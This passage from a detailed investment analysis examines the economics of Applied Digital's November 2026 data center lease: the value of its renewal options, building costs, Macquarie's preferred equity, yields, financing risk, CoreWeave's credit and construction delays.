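The Delta Forge 2 lease also comes to $12.7 billion. Its 15 renewal years would bring in $7.5 billion, slightly more than the November lease's renewal years, but from 210 MW instead of 150 MW. Renewal rent therefore averages about $2.38 million per megawatt-year at Delta Forge 2 and $3.24 million, or 36% more, under the November lease. The totals Applied Digital announced for Polaris Forge 3, which has the same tenant as Delta Forge 2, also work out to $2.38 million.

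Some of that gap arises because the November renewals cover years 19 to 33, while those at Delta Forge 2 cover years 16 to 30, before rent has risen as far. If rents follow the escalators inferred earlier, the November tenant would pay an average of about $2.97 million in years 16 to 30, or 25% more than the Delta Forge 2 tenant.

### Present value

A dollar of rent due in 2061 is worth much less than a dollar due in 2029, because the owner has to wait longer for it and may never receive it. Present value accounts for this by discounting each payment at a fixed annual rate, called the discount rate. At 10% a year, a dollar due 18 years after the building opens is worth 18 cents on opening day, and a dollar due after 33 years is worth about 4 cents.

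For rent that starts at R and rises by a fraction g each year, with payments at the end of each year and a discount rate of r, the present value of N years is:

R × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^N] / (r − g)

The estimates here use the first-year rent of $231 million and the 3% escalator inferred earlier. Applied Digital (2025) confirmed that its first two CoreWeave leases have escalators.

At a 10% discount rate, 18 years of rent are worth 9.91 times the first year's rent, or about $2.29 billion. All 33 years are worth 12.65 times, or $2.92 billion. The renewals are therefore worth $0.63 billion if the tenant is certain to use all of them. They make up 57% of the headline total but about 22% of its present value.

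The next table shows the same calculation at 7% and with a 50% chance that the tenant stays for all 15 extra years. For comparison, Applied Digital pays 6.75% and 9.25% on its two large bond issues. All values are for rent before the owner's costs.

| Assumptions | Base term | Renewals | Renewals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, certain renewal | $5.40 billion | $7.30 billion | 57% |
| 10%, certain renewal | $2.29 billion | $0.63 billion | 22% |
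| 10%, 50% chance of renewal | $2.29 billion | $0.32 billion | 12% |
| 7%, certain renewal | $2.86 billion | $1.26 billion | 31% |
| 7%, 50% chance of renewal | $2.86 billion | $0.63 billion | 18% |

Lowering the discount rate from 10% to 7% doubles the value of the renewals but raises the value of the base term by only a quarter, because the renewal payments are further away. Choosing a low rate can therefore make the options look much more valuable. A low rate is easier to defend for the base term, when an investment-grade company owes the rent, than for years the company has not agreed to.

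The escalator matters much less. If rent rose only 1% a year and then jumped at the first renewal, the same totals, discounted at 10%, would be worth $2.40 billion for the base term and $0.65 billion for the renewals. But the jump would have to be almost 40%, which would give the tenant a strong reason to leave.

These values are as of the start of service in 2028. Discounting them back to the November 2026 signing would reduce the figures calculated at a 10% rate by roughly an eighth and leave the percentage shares unchanged.

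The two leases with the same $12.7 billion headline value also differ in present value. At a 10% discount rate, and assuming renewal is certain, the full 30 years of the Delta Forge 2 lease are worth about $3.40 billion at the start of service, compared with $2.92 billion for the November lease. Delta Forge 2 is larger, so it earns more in its early years, and it collects the full sum three years sooner. The November lease is worth more per megawatt, at $19.5 million compared with $16.2 million.

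### One decision or three

A single 50% chance of extension is appropriate if the tenant makes one decision for all 15 years. If the November lease instead has three five-year options, as most of the earlier leases do, the tenant can leave in about 2046, 2051 or 2056.

| Years of the lease | Rent | Present value at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 23 | $2.1 billion | $0.28 billion |
| 24 to 28 | $2.4 billion | $0.20 billion |
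| 29 to 33 | $2.8 billion | $0.15 billion |

The last five years add the most to the headline figure but are worth the least. If the tenant had a 50% chance of renewing at each decision, it would have only a one-in-eight chance of staying to the end, and the renewals would be worth about $0.21 billion instead of $0.32 billion. That estimate is probably too low, since a tenant that has just renewed once is more likely than most to renew again.

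These figures also assume that Applied Digital earns nothing if the tenant leaves, but it would still have a building with a grid connection. If there is a 50% chance of a full renewal in 2046, and a new tenant would otherwise take a year to find and pay 60% of the old rent, the income after 2046 is worth about $0.49 billion at a 10% discount rate. Applied Digital might also have to refit the building before anyone else would take it, and it would have few customers to choose from because not many companies can use 150 MW in one place.

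### What counts in the accounts

Under ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases, a renewal period counts as part of the lease only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to use the option. Applied Digital describes this test in its annual report for the leases where it is the tenant, and the standard applies the same test to landlords.

The company evidently does not regard its tenants as reasonably certain to renew. The $35.8 billion of minimum payments in its accounts is close to the base-term total and far below the total with every option exercised.

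If the November lease gets the same treatment, Applied Digital will report rent of about $300 million a year, which is the base-term total spread evenly over 18 years. Counting the renewals would raise reported rent to $385 million a year from the start, although the tenant would pay only about $231 million in cash in the first year. The strict test prevents the company from reporting income now that depends on a renewal decision due in 2046.

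### When would the tenant renew?

A tenant will renew if its rent under the lease is lower than the cost of alternatives such as renting elsewhere or building its own data center. If rent rises at the inferred escalator rate, it would be about $2.62 million per megawatt in the first renewal year, or $393 million for the building.

Whether that is cheap depends on how fast rents rise elsewhere. If the market rent for a comparable building starts at $1.54 million in 2028 and rises 2% a year, it will be about $2.20 million by then. The tenant would be paying 19% above the market rent, or an extra $63 million a year. It could leave, or threaten to leave and ask for a lower rent. If market rents rise 4% a year, the market rent will be $3.11 million and the tenant will almost certainly stay.

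So the tenant can keep the benefit of a rising market and escape much of the cost of a falling one. Suppose the market rent in 2046 is equally likely to be $1.6 million or $3.6 million per megawatt, an average of $2.6 million. In the strong market, the tenant renews at $2.62 million. In the weak market, the owner gets $1.6 million, either from this tenant or from another. The owner's average is then $2.11 million, about 19% less than the average market rent, even though the renewal rent is close to that average.

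The cost of moving reduces the tenant's advantage. The tenant would have to find another site with enough power, fit it out and transfer its work without interrupting its services. It might accept a rent somewhat above the market to avoid this. But it will probably have replaced its computers several times by 2046, and if it times the last replacement for the end of the lease, it can install the new machines elsewhere.

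Applied Digital warns in its risk factors that revenue could suffer if a major customer does not renew or decides to "renew on terms less favorable to us than its current terms." It also warns that customers may build their own data centers or expand the ones they have. Hyperscalers already do this on a large scale, so a threat to leave would be credible.

### If the rent resets to market

All of this assumes that the lease fixes the renewal rent in advance. Some leases instead reset it to the market rate when the tenant extends, usually with an appraiser to settle disagreements. The option would then secure the tenant's right to stay, but not a below-market rent.

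With a reset, the $7.3 billion would be based on Applied Digital's forecast of market rents in the 2040s and 2050s, and the escalator inferred from the totals would partly reflect that forecast. An investor would also have to forecast those rents to value the renewals. The next table values them at a 10% discount rate, with market rents starting at $1.54 million per megawatt in 2028. It assumes that the tenant stays and negotiates a fixed rent down to the market rate if the market is lower.

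| Yearly growth in market rents | Renewals at a fixed rent | Renewals at market rent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 3% | $0.63 billion | $0.63 billion |
| 4% | $0.63 billion | $0.80 billion |

In every row, the owner does at least as well with a reset as with fixed rent. Fixed rent would help the owner only if the tenant stayed and paid more than the market rate, for instance because moving was too expensive.

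Applied Digital has not disclosed which kind of option the November tenant has, but some signs point to fixed renewal rents. When it announced Polaris Forge 3, Applied Digital gave a total for its whole portfolio that assumed tenants exercise the options "in accordance with their terms," which suggests that the contracts set the rents. Average renewal rents are also the same at Polaris Forge 3, in the north, and Delta Forge 2, in the south, although market rents could well differ between the two. But the company may have used one forecast for both.

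Applied Digital has previously given a tenant an option at a rent agreed in advance. CoreWeave had an option on a third building at Polaris Forge 1, on terms that Applied Digital described as substantially the same as for the first two buildings, "including the same rent and escalators." That option was for more space rather than more time, and CoreWeave exercised it within months.

### Will anyone want the building in 2046?

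The main reason to renew would be the site's large, working power connection. Applied Digital cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that US data centers could be short of more than 45 gigawatts of power by 2030. In such a market, the connection would be valuable whatever the condition of the building. However, the forecast ends 16 years before the tenant first decides whether to renew. If power stays scarce and expensive, utilities and developers will have had those years to build more supply.

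The equipment will probably age faster than the site. Applied Digital depreciates each kind of asset over its expected useful life. The dates below assume the building opens in 2028.

| Asset | Expected life | Fully written off |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical infrastructure | 15 years | 2043 |
| Mechanical infrastructure, such as cooling | 20 years | 2048 |
| Building | 39 years | 2067 |

By these estimates, the electrical plant will reach the end of its life before the base term ends, and the cooling plant will do so two years into the renewals. Only the building will last until 2061. At the end of May 2026, land and buildings made up 22% of the cost of the company's completed property. The other 78% was assets with expected lives of 30 years or less, though this includes its bitcoin sites and some computing equipment. Accounting lives are rough guides, and well-maintained plant often runs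 longer.

Equipment can also become outdated while it still works. Applied Digital argues that each generation of AI chips packs more power into a rack, the cabinet that holds the computers, and that most older data centers can't handle the load. That is a good reason to lease a new building from the company today, but by 2046 the building leased in November will be 18 years old, and a competitor with a newer one could make the same argument against it. Chips could also become easier to cool, or AI models could need less computing power, and then the tenant might not need the space.

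Applied Digital warns that its power and cooling systems are "difficult and expensive to upgrade" and that it may be unable to pass on the cost. It has not disclosed who would pay for a major refit under the November lease. If the owner had to spend $500 million in 2046 to keep the tenant, the value of the renewals at the start of service would fall by about $90 million, or 14% of the $0.63 billion.

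Someone is therefore more likely to pay for the site in 2046 than this tenant is to pay $2.62 million per megawatt for this building. Investors will have some evidence before then, because earlier leases will reach the end of their base terms first. CoreWeave's first building opened in October 2025, so its base term should end in 2040, and the other leases signed before November 2026 should follow by about 2043 if construction stays on schedule.

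## Building cost, borrowing and the owner's return

Applied Digital has not disclosed what the building for the November lease will cost. Its borrowing for two similar projects suggests about $13 million per megawatt, or $1.95 billion for 150 MW. At that cost, the first year's income would comfortably cover interest at 7%. But Applied Digital's shareholders could wait years for any of the cash, because Macquarie, which supplies most of the equity, is paid first.

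### Cost per megawatt

Management's cost estimate for Polaris Forge 2 now looks too low. In the autumn of 2025, the company expected the 300 MW campus to cost $3 billion, according to BitcoinMiningStock. That is $10 million per megawatt, and a few months later the company borrowed more than that per megawatt for the first 200 MW. The figures below come from Applied Digital's July results. Notes are a kind of bond, and the coupon is the fixed yearly interest on their face value.

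| Project | Critical IT load | Notes | Coupon | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 2 | 200 MW | $2.15 billion, due 2031 | 6.75% | $10.75 million |
| Polaris Forge 1, fourth building | 150 MW | $1.59 billion, due 2031 | 7% | $10.6 million |

The Polaris Forge 1 building is the better comparison because it is the same size as the November building. The Polaris Forge 2 notes may also fund work shared with another 100 MW that the company had not leased out.

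The cost of a building includes the owners' money as well as debt. Under their January 2025 funding agreement, Applied Digital and Macquarie would together contribute at least $3.25 million per megawatt at Polaris Forge 1. Adding that to the notes gives a cost of about $13.9 million per megawatt for the fourth building.

But some of this money goes to lenders and advisers. About a year separates the sale of the notes from the planned opening, and interest over that year comes to about $0.7 million per megawatt. Fees probably add another $0.3 million. In the nine months to February 2026, Applied Digital paid $81 million of financing costs while borrowing $2.5 billion, according to its quarterly report to the securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2026). After interest and fees, about $12.8 million per megawatt is left for the building, or slightly more if the company earns interest on the money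 before spending it.

Applied Digital's accounts suggest a lower figure for its first AI building. The company recorded $14.1 million of depreciation on it in the three months to May 2026, or about $56 million a year. If the building's parts last 20 years on average, it cost about $1.1 billion, or $11 million per megawatt. But the building is older and smaller, and the 20-year average life is a guess based on the company's accounting policies.

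The estimates below therefore use $13 million per megawatt, with $12 million and $15 million as alternatives. The $12 million figure is plausible if the new building shares land and power equipment with existing ones. Cummins said in July that expanding existing campuses would improve returns for this reason. The $15 million figure allows for a cost overrun of about 15%.

### Where the money comes from

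Applied Digital starts a project with its own cash and some corporate borrowing. By July it had a credit line with $430 million committed, which it can draw on before and after it signs a lease.

The next layer of funding is usually preferred equity, an ownership stake that earns a fixed dividend and ranks behind lenders but ahead of ordinary owners. In January 2025, Macquarie Asset Management (2025) announced a program of up to $5 billion, under which its funds would invest $2.25 million for each megawatt Applied Digital leased. Applied Digital would put in at least $1 million per megawatt at Polaris Forge 1 and $750,000 at later projects, where Macquarie would thus supply three quarters of the equity. In July, Mohmand, the finance chief, described the same split for the three newest campuses.

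On those terms, Macquarie would put $337.5 million into the November building and Applied Digital would put in $112.5 million. Lenders would have to supply the other $1.5 billion of the $1.95 billion cost.

However, Macquarie has agreed to invest only up to $900 million of the $5 billion, in Polaris Forge 1. It has a right of first refusal to provide the other $4.1 billion for later projects, but does not have to invest it. That right lasts 30 months from the first closing in October 2025, so it should run until about April 2028 unless the companies have changed it. The $4.1 billion is more than enough for this 150 MW lease, since it would cover more than 1,800 MW at $2.25 million per MW.

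Most of the money comes from *project financing*, which is debt secured on one data center and its lease. A subsidiary usually borrows it, and the lenders have a claim on that project's rent before Macquarie or Applied Digital receives any.

The stages can overlap. TipRanks reported that Macquarie's first payment for Polaris Forge 1 was $112.5 million, and that Applied Digital could draw more once it closed a project loan. By the end of February 2026 the company had drawn the full $900 million. It also expected the outside money to let it recover more than $300 million of its own investment in the campus. It can spend that cash on the next site, which lets a fairly small company build several campuses at once.

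### The November bridge loan and the 2027 financing

Applied Digital announced the new lease and a $300 million bridge loan on 23 November. The loan funds Delta Forge 1, not the new lease, and covers costs until longer-term funding arrives. It lasts 364 days and charges interest at three percentage points over the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a benchmark for short-term dollar loans.

Applied Digital has before announced a lease at one campus together with a loan for another. In April it announced the Delta Forge 1 lease and plans to borrow up to $300 million for Polaris Forge 1 (Data Center Frontier). It closed that bridge loan, also for 364 days, on 4 May and repaid it with proceeds from the 7% notes it sold in June (Applied Digital, 2026).

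The May loan's interest rate was 2.75 points over SOFR, a quarter of a point lower than the November loan's. The difference is only $750,000 a year, but the November loan would normally have the lower rate, because the tenant at Delta Forge 1 has better credit than CoreWeave, the tenant at Polaris Forge 1. Lenders may have been charging more in general by November. They may also care less about the tenant's credit on a loan this short, because they expect new borrowing to repay it.

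Cummins said on 2 November that roughly 800 MW still needed funding, according to Scott. That figure matches the 810 MW at the three newest campuses. Mohmand expects to arrange the project debt in early 2027. The table estimates each project's funding need at $10.6 million per megawatt, which is what Applied Digital borrowed for its fourth building at Polaris Forge 1.

| Project | Critical IT load | Expected start of operations | Estimated project debt |
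|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | Mid-2027 | $3.2 billion |
| Polaris Forge 3 | 300 MW | Second half of 2027 | $3.2 billion |
| Delta Forge 2 | 210 MW | First half of 2028 | $2.2 billion |
| November lease | 150 MW | First half of 2028 | $1.6 billion |

Applied Digital needs to raise about $8.6 billion for campuses it leased out earlier, or about $10.2 billion including the November building. Raising the money in early 2027 would leave enough time to repay the Delta Forge 1 bridge loan, which is due in late November 2027.

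Applied Digital has not said when it will borrow for the new building. It sold the notes for the fourth building at Polaris Forge 1 about a year before that building's planned opening. With the same lead time, it would borrow for this one in the first half of 2027, when it may still be selling debt for the other campuses. Investors who have just bought several billion dollars of its notes might want a higher interest rate to buy more.

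### Macquarie's terms

Macquarie's investment is much more expensive than the notes. At Polaris Forge 1, its preferred units pay a 12.75% annual dividend, compounded twice a year. The rate rises by 0.875 percentage points in October 2030 and again in October 2031, then rises further from 2035, to a maximum of 16.75%. Macquarie gets another two percentage points if certain defaults or other trigger events remain uncorrected.

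Macquarie's dividend also depends on what lenders charge. If the average interest rate on certain project debt exceeds 8.75%, the dividend rate rises by the difference. The shareholders would then bear both the higher interest and the higher dividend.

Applied Digital can pay the dividend in cash or in kind until October 2035. If it pays in kind, the dividend is added to the amount owed to Macquarie, and the added amount then earns dividends too. In the nine months to February 2026, the company paid $32 million of dividends in kind.

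Macquarie is also entitled to at least 1.8 times its investment. Under the original agreement, it owns 15% of the common equity and Applied Digital owns the other 85%. The 1.8 times minimum matters most if Applied Digital wants to buy Macquarie out early. With a 12.75% dividend left unpaid, $1 takes nearly five years to grow to $1.80. A buyout after two and a half years, the earliest the Polaris Forge 1 terms allow, would give Macquarie a return of more than 26% a year. Applied Digital would also have to pay a 20% premium for Macquarie's common units.

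The order of payment matters even more to shareholders than the dividend rate does. After lenders and running costs, spare cash from Polaris Forge 1 goes in this order:

1. to Macquarie, for certain losses it is entitled to recover, if any
2. to Macquarie, for unpaid dividends
3. to Macquarie, until it has received its full redemption amount
4. to the owners of the common equity, in proportion to their holdings

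Applied Digital does not share in these payments until the fourth step, so its 85% stake gives it less than 85% of the cash in the early years, and possibly none.

These terms cover Polaris Forge 1, which CoreWeave leases. Macquarie may accept less favorable terms for a building with an investment-grade tenant, and Applied Digital could look for cheaper equity if Macquarie turns the project down. The estimates below use the Polaris Forge 1 terms because Applied Digital has not announced different ones.

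### Yield on cost

The usual measure of a developer's return is *yield on cost*, which is yearly net operating income divided by the cost of building the data center. It doesn't depend on how the developer finances construction.

The first-year rent inferred earlier from the announced totals is about $231 million. If Applied Digital keeps 90% of it after running costs that the tenant does not reimburse, net operating income is about $208 million. The company has kept a similar share at its first AI building, where unreimbursed costs were $4.2 million in the three months to May 2026. Scaled to a full year and 150 MW, that would be about $25 million, close to the $23 million assumed here. Property tax could raise these costs, since the company recorded only $0.2 million of it on its AI buildings in the whole year.

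The next table assumes that debt covers 80% of the cost, close to the share implied by the $10.6 million of notes per megawatt at Polaris Forge 1. It uses two interest rates: 7%, the coupon on Applied Digital's June 2026 notes, and 9.25%, the coupon on its November 2025 notes.

| Cost per MW | Total cost | First-year yield on cost | Left after interest at 7% | Left after interest at 9.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
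| $12 million | $1.80 billion | 11.6% | $107 million | $75 million |
| $13 million | $1.95 billion | 10.7% | $99 million | $64 million |
| $15 million | $2.25 billion | 9.2% | $82 million | $41 million |

If the building costs $13 million per megawatt and the debt carries 7% interest, the $99 million left after interest is a 25% return on $390 million of equity. About $42 million of that is the building's 10.7% yield on the equity. The other $57 million comes from borrowing at 7% to fund a building that yields 10.7%. In the worst case shown, the building yields 9.2% and the debt costs 9.25%, so the owners gain nothing from borrowing.

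First-year yield leaves out the annual rent increases that should raise the owner's return and the wear on the building that reduces it. One way to include both is to calculate the yearly return over the 18-year base term, assuming the building is worth nothing at the end. That return is about 12.0% if the building costs $12 million per megawatt, 10.8% at $13 million and 8.8% at $15 million. So even with the cost overrun, the project can earn more than 7%, but not 9.25%, without any income from renewals or a later tenant.

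### What reaches shareholders

After paying interest, Applied Digital must also repay principal and pay Macquarie's dividend. The next table shows how the first year's income is divided for a $1.95 billion building with $1.56 billion of debt. It assumes that Applied Digital repays the debt in equal yearly payments over the base term, as with a home mortgage, and that Macquarie supplies three quarters of the equity, or $293 million. In the 9.25% case, Macquarie's dividend rate rises to 13.25% because the interest rate on the debt is half a point above the 8.75% threshold.

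| First full year | Debt at 7% | Debt at 9.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Net operating income | $208 million | $208 million |
| Interest | $109 million | $144 million |
| *Left after interest* | *$99 million* | *$64 million* |
| Principal repayment | $46 million | $37 million |
| *Left for equity* | *$53 million* | *$27 million* |
| Macquarie's dividend | $37 million | $39 million |
| *Left after Macquarie's dividend* | *$16 million* | *Shortfall of $12 million* |

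The shortfall would not put the company in default, since it could pay part of the dividend in kind. On the Polaris Forge 1 terms, the $16 million in the other column would go to Macquarie toward its redemption amount, not to shareholders.

Applied Digital may not repay principal this quickly. Its notes fall due after about five years, and it could pay only interest until then and refinance them, which would let it repay Macquarie sooner. If Macquarie invests 18 months before the building opens and its dividends accumulate until opening day, Applied Digital would owe it about $350 million that day. If all the cash left after interest went to Macquarie and rent rose 3% a year, Applied Digital would finish paying this off in the fifth year at 7% and in the eighth year at 9.25%. Buying out Macquarie's common units would take longer.

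That difference could determine who controls the building. At Polaris Forge 1, Macquarie can demand a sale if it still holds its preferred units seven years after the first closing. Under the same term, it could demand a sale of the November building five and a half years after opening. Applied Digital would have paid off the units by then with debt at 7%, but at 9.25% it would still owe Macquarie money and might have to borrow more to avoid a sale.

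Shareholders benefit during those years because each payment to Macquarie reduces the claims that rank ahead of their stake. They would own 85% of the equity in a building with more than a decade of committed rent left. But they would have waited a long time for cash, and valuing the company by multiplying its rent by a profit margin ignores that wait.

### Testing Cummins's "low double digits"

On 18 November, five days before the company announced the lease, Cummins described the business on CNBC. Scott quotes him as saying Applied Digital gets "yields in the low double digits" from customers, borrows in "the kind of 7% range" and keeps the difference "in locked in contracts."

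The November lease fits the first part of that description. Its estimated first-year yield is 10.7% at $13 million per megawatt and 11.6% at $12 million. But Cummins was talking about the whole business, and the Delta Forge 2 lease has a first-year yield of only about 9.6% at $13 million per megawatt. This helps explain why the analyst Grondahl asked about low returns on the three newest campuses. Cummins replied in part that the company's cost estimates were fairly conservative. If Delta Forge 2 costs $12 million per megawatt, its yield rises to 10.4%.

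He may also have been using the average rent over the lease. On that basis, Delta Forge 2 yields about 11.4% at $13 million per megawatt, and the November lease yields 13.8%. Using the average makes the early years look better than they are, because the rent starts well below its average while the owner pays full interest from the start.

The 7% figure is accurate for Applied Digital's most recent notes, but it leaves out the cost of Macquarie's money. If debt covers 80% of the building cost and Macquarie covers 15%, the average cost of this outside funding is about 7.9% with notes at 7%, and 9.9% with notes at 9.25%. With notes at 7%, the gap between the November lease's first-year yield and the cost of funding is closer to 2.8 points than to the 3.7 implied by Cummins's description. With notes at 9.25%, the gap falls to 0.8 points.

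### How much of the spread is locked in?

The rent is the most secure part of the calculation because the tenant has committed to 18 years, subject to delivery and any termination rights. If the rent rises 3% a year and the interest rate stays fixed, the gap between income and interest would widen. By the fifth year, net operating income would be about $234 million, or 12% of the building's cost.

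Applied Digital's borrowing costs have also fallen. It paid 9.25% on its first notes for Polaris Forge 1 and 7% on the June notes for the same campus, after CoreWeave strengthened the support for its leases. Mohmand said in July that the older notes' yield premium over safer debt had shrunk, which could let the company replace them more cheaply. He expected favorable rates on the next three campuses because their tenant has high investment-grade credit. He argued that leasing directly to such a tenant keeps funding cheap for the whole lease, while leases that depend on another company's guarantee become uncertain after the first five years.

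Applied Digital's notes so far give only limited support for the idea that a stronger tenant means cheaper debt. The notes for Polaris Forge 2, which has an investment-grade tenant, have the lower coupon, 6.75%. But they sold for 98 cents on the dollar, so buyers earn about 7.2% a year if they hold them to maturity, slightly more than the 7% on the CoreWeave building's notes, which sold at full price. The comparison is imperfect because market conditions changed between the two sales, and CoreWeave had agreed to move its building's lease to a subsidiary once the subsidiary obtained an investment-grade rating.

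The company has fixed the rent for the November building but apparently not the interest rate on its debt. Each additional percentage point would add $15.6 million a year in interest on $1.56 billion of debt. If the rate is above about 8.4%, the first year's income can't cover interest, principal repaid over the base term and Macquarie's dividend in cash. In November 2025, Applied Digital paid a little under one percentage point more than that.

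As far as outsiders can tell, the construction cost is not settled either. An extra $1 million per megawatt would add $150 million to the total and cut the first-year yield by almost 0.8 percentage points. The tenant's rent would presumably stay the same, so the owners would bear the overrun.

Selling the notes will fix Applied Digital's interest rate for only part of the lease. If they last five years like the earlier ones, the company will have to replace them in about 2032, with some 14 years of the base term left. Rent would be higher by then, so if the company had repaid no principal and had to borrow at 9.25%, it would have about $90 million a year left after interest, compared with $64 million at that rate in the first year. Later refinancings could be harder because each new lender would have fewer years of committed rent to rely on.

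## What could delay or reduce the income, and how investors responded

The November tenant owes no rent until Applied Digital hands over the building, and most of the money will arrive in the 2030s and 2040s. Payments under the company's earlier leases follow the same pattern. The table shows the minimum payments under those leases from the company's 7 October quarterly filing, as reported in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026). The fourth row is an estimate, obtained by subtracting the other rows from the total.

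| Period | Minimum payments due | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| To May 2027 | $468 million | 1% |
| Year to May 2028 | $1.58 billion | 4% |
| Year to May 2029 | $2.36 billion | 7% |
| June 2029 to May 2031 | About $4.7 billion | 13% |
| After May 2031 | $26.6 billion | 75% |
| **Total** | **$35.7 billion** | |

Based on the starting rent and escalator estimated earlier, if the whole building leased in November opens at the start of April 2028, about $0.76 billion of the lease's $5.4 billion will be due by May 2031 and the other 86% later.

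Investors can also use this schedule to look for delays, because a late opening moves payments into later years. Between May and August 2026, payments moved earlier, with the amount due after May 2031 falling by $0.5 billion while the total fell by only $0.1 billion. Applied Digital may have brought some opening dates forward, or tenants may have agreed to pay some rent sooner. The August schedule showed no sign of a general delay.

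### Raising the money

Applied Digital ended August with about $6.4 billion of debt and $2.95 billion of cash, compared with $4.2 billion of cash three months earlier. Cash fell even though the company sold $1.59 billion of notes in June, because capital spending for the quarter was about $2.07 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026).

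At that rate, $2.95 billion would last a little over four months, until about early January 2027. The company also has its credit line, the November bridge loan and Macquarie's equity, and it could slow spending at campuses that lack permanent funding. But it can't move all of its cash freely between projects. At the end of May, it classed more than half as restricted.

The plan to arrange project debt in early 2027 therefore leaves little room for delay. The first sign of trouble would be Applied Digital not selling a large amount of notes that spring, or taking out more short-term bridge loans.

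The company has few repayments to make while it builds. Scott reported in October that more than 80% of its debt principal falls due in or after fiscal 2031, which begins in June 2030. But its three large note issues all fall due in 2030 or 2031, so it will have to refinance most of its current debt within a period of about two years.

Journalists have put Applied Digital's interest for the quarter to August at both $77.4 million (Prior) and $113.1 million (Scott). The lower figure is probably net of the interest the company earns on its cash, since it reports interest expense that way. The $35.7 million difference would be a 4% annual return on about $3.6 billion, roughly the average cash balance over the quarter. The higher figure might instead include interest added to construction costs. If interest income does explain the gap, $113.1 million is the better guide to future costs, because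 the cash will shrink as the company spends it.

Both figures exceed the quarter's $65.8 million of base rent, which is unsurprising because the company has borrowed for buildings it hasn't finished. Only 100 MW earned rent for the whole quarter, and another 75 MW earned rent for two months. A further 75 MW was running by early October. At the first building's rate, all 250 MW would bring in about $110 million a quarter, close to the higher interest figure.

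The company still needs about $10.2 billion of project debt, as estimated in the previous section. Interest on that debt would be about $180 million a quarter at 7%, or $235 million at 9.25%, and the buildings it pays for will earn nothing until they open.

Financing conditions could also worsen before Applied Digital borrows. Jeffrey Buchbinder, chief equity strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, warned on the day of the lease announcement that rising financing costs could make some projects unworkable. He also cited Bloomberg estimates that the six largest US hyperscalers will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning they will spend more cash than their businesses generate. A hyperscaler with good credit can do that for years and still pay its rent. It is more likely to sign fewer new leases than to miss rent, which would hurt Applied Digital's growth before it hurt the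 income from this building.

### CoreWeave's finances

CoreWeave is under much more pressure than the hyperscalers. It expected $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion of interest expense in the fourth quarter of 2026, and its bonds due in 2031 reportedly yielded close to 18% on 25 November, according to Scott. Investors who demand 18% see a serious risk of default. CoreWeave would struggle to borrow much more at that rate.

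CoreWeave's take-or-pay lease obliges it to pay rent, but Applied Digital is still exposed if CoreWeave runs out of money. Scott, by contrast, argues that the lease limits Applied Digital's direct exposure, and that the real risk is CoreWeave's lenders withdrawing their support. Applied Digital's main protections are the parent guarantee and the $50 million letter of credit it obtained in March. Once CoreWeave occupies all 400 MW at Polaris Forge 1, $50 million will cover less than four weeks of its rent.

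CoreWeave doesn't owe any of the rent on the November building, and project lenders there would have first claim on the hyperscaler's payments. CoreWeave's problems could still make the building harder to fund. Applied Digital has sold two large note issues that depend on CoreWeave's rent, and if they fell in price, investors might want a higher yield on the company's next notes. Applied Digital also has to put its own money into each new project, and it would have less to invest if cash from Polaris Forge 1 stopped coming in.

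The November lease reduces CoreWeave's share of contracted revenue from 30% to about 26%. Applied Digital currently depends on CoreWeave more than that share suggests, because CoreWeave is the tenant for all 250 MW that was running in October and so pays all of the base rent. CoreWeave's share of the rent will fall as Polaris Forge 2 and the southern campuses open, mostly in 2027.

### Power and permits

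The delivery date depends on utility arrangements and regulatory approvals, as Faisal reported, and outsiders can't check either until they know the site. Management considers power the biggest constraint on the company's growth, according to Scott.

Applied Digital broke ground at Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, despite what CRN's *Applied Digital Sales Rise Amid AI Data Center Demand* described as significant community pushback. The company needed further power agreements to expand that campus from 300 MW to 1 GW, and the tenant's right of first refusal over the added space depended on the same power. The building leased in November is more likely to be at one of the Delta Forge campuses, but a third building there would also need more power unless the existing connection has room for it.

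Buchbinder expects political opposition to slow data center construction, "though probably not until 2028." If he is right about the timing, the building leased in November should have its main permits by then, but a power line or substation it needs might not.

Basis Desk also found in the November investor presentation that Applied Digital usually takes 14 to 18 months to construct a building. Even at 14 months, it has to start construction by the end of April 2027 to finish the building by the end of June 2028. If it starts later, it will have to deliver late, build faster than usual or hand over part of the building first.

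In October, Cummins argued that new restrictions on development in coastal and metropolitan areas make the company's existing sites harder for competitors to copy. That is a good argument for the value of a site that already has power and permits, but it is less reassuring about an expansion that still needs them, because local opposition can spread to Applied Digital's own sites.

### Construction

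Applied Digital's delivery record is good but short. It opened its first 100 MW in October 2025 and another 75 MW on 30 June 2026, both on schedule by its own account. It had delivered a third block, also of 75 MW, by early October. All three were at Polaris Forge 1, for the same tenant.

Applied Digital's executives expect to put more than 600 MW into service in the twelve months from October 2026, up from 250 MW in the previous twelve. That will be much harder, because the company would have to open buildings more than twice as fast and at several campuses at once, including its first in Louisiana.

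Polaris Forge 2 may already be behind schedule. While Applied Digital was still negotiating the lease there, CRN reported that the first 200 MW would come online in 2026. As of October 2026, the company expected to have 300 MW running in North Dakota by the end of the year. Polaris Forge 1 accounts for 250 MW of that, which leaves 50 MW for Polaris Forge 2. Either the other 150 MW has slipped into 2027, or CRN simplified a plan in which only part of the 200 MW would open in 2026.

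Applied Digital tries to limit delays with what it calls its franchise model, in which a core team repeats the same design, construction and operating methods at each campus. This should reduce design mistakes and help the company order equipment early. It helps less when local electricians are scarce or a utility finishes a substation late.

Investors can first check progress in the results due on 6 January, which should show whether North Dakota reached 300 MW. Management's profit target is a weaker test, because the company could meet it while opening a third less capacity than planned. In September, Scott reported that the company aimed to reach annual net operating income of $1 billion within a year. At the rents in the company's accounts, that would take about 400 MW on top of October's 250 MW, compared with the 600 MW it plans to open.

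### What a six-month delay would cost

If the building leased in November were due to open in full on 1 April 2028 but opened on 1 October instead, the effect on rent would depend on whether the 18-year term starts at delivery or ends on a fixed date. Applied Digital has not disclosed which. The table uses the starting rent of $231 million, the 3% escalator and a 10% discount rate.

| | Term runs from delivery | Fixed end date |
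|---|---|---|
| Total base-term rent | $5.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Rent lost | None | About $190 million |
| Fall in present value | About $107 million | About $138 million |

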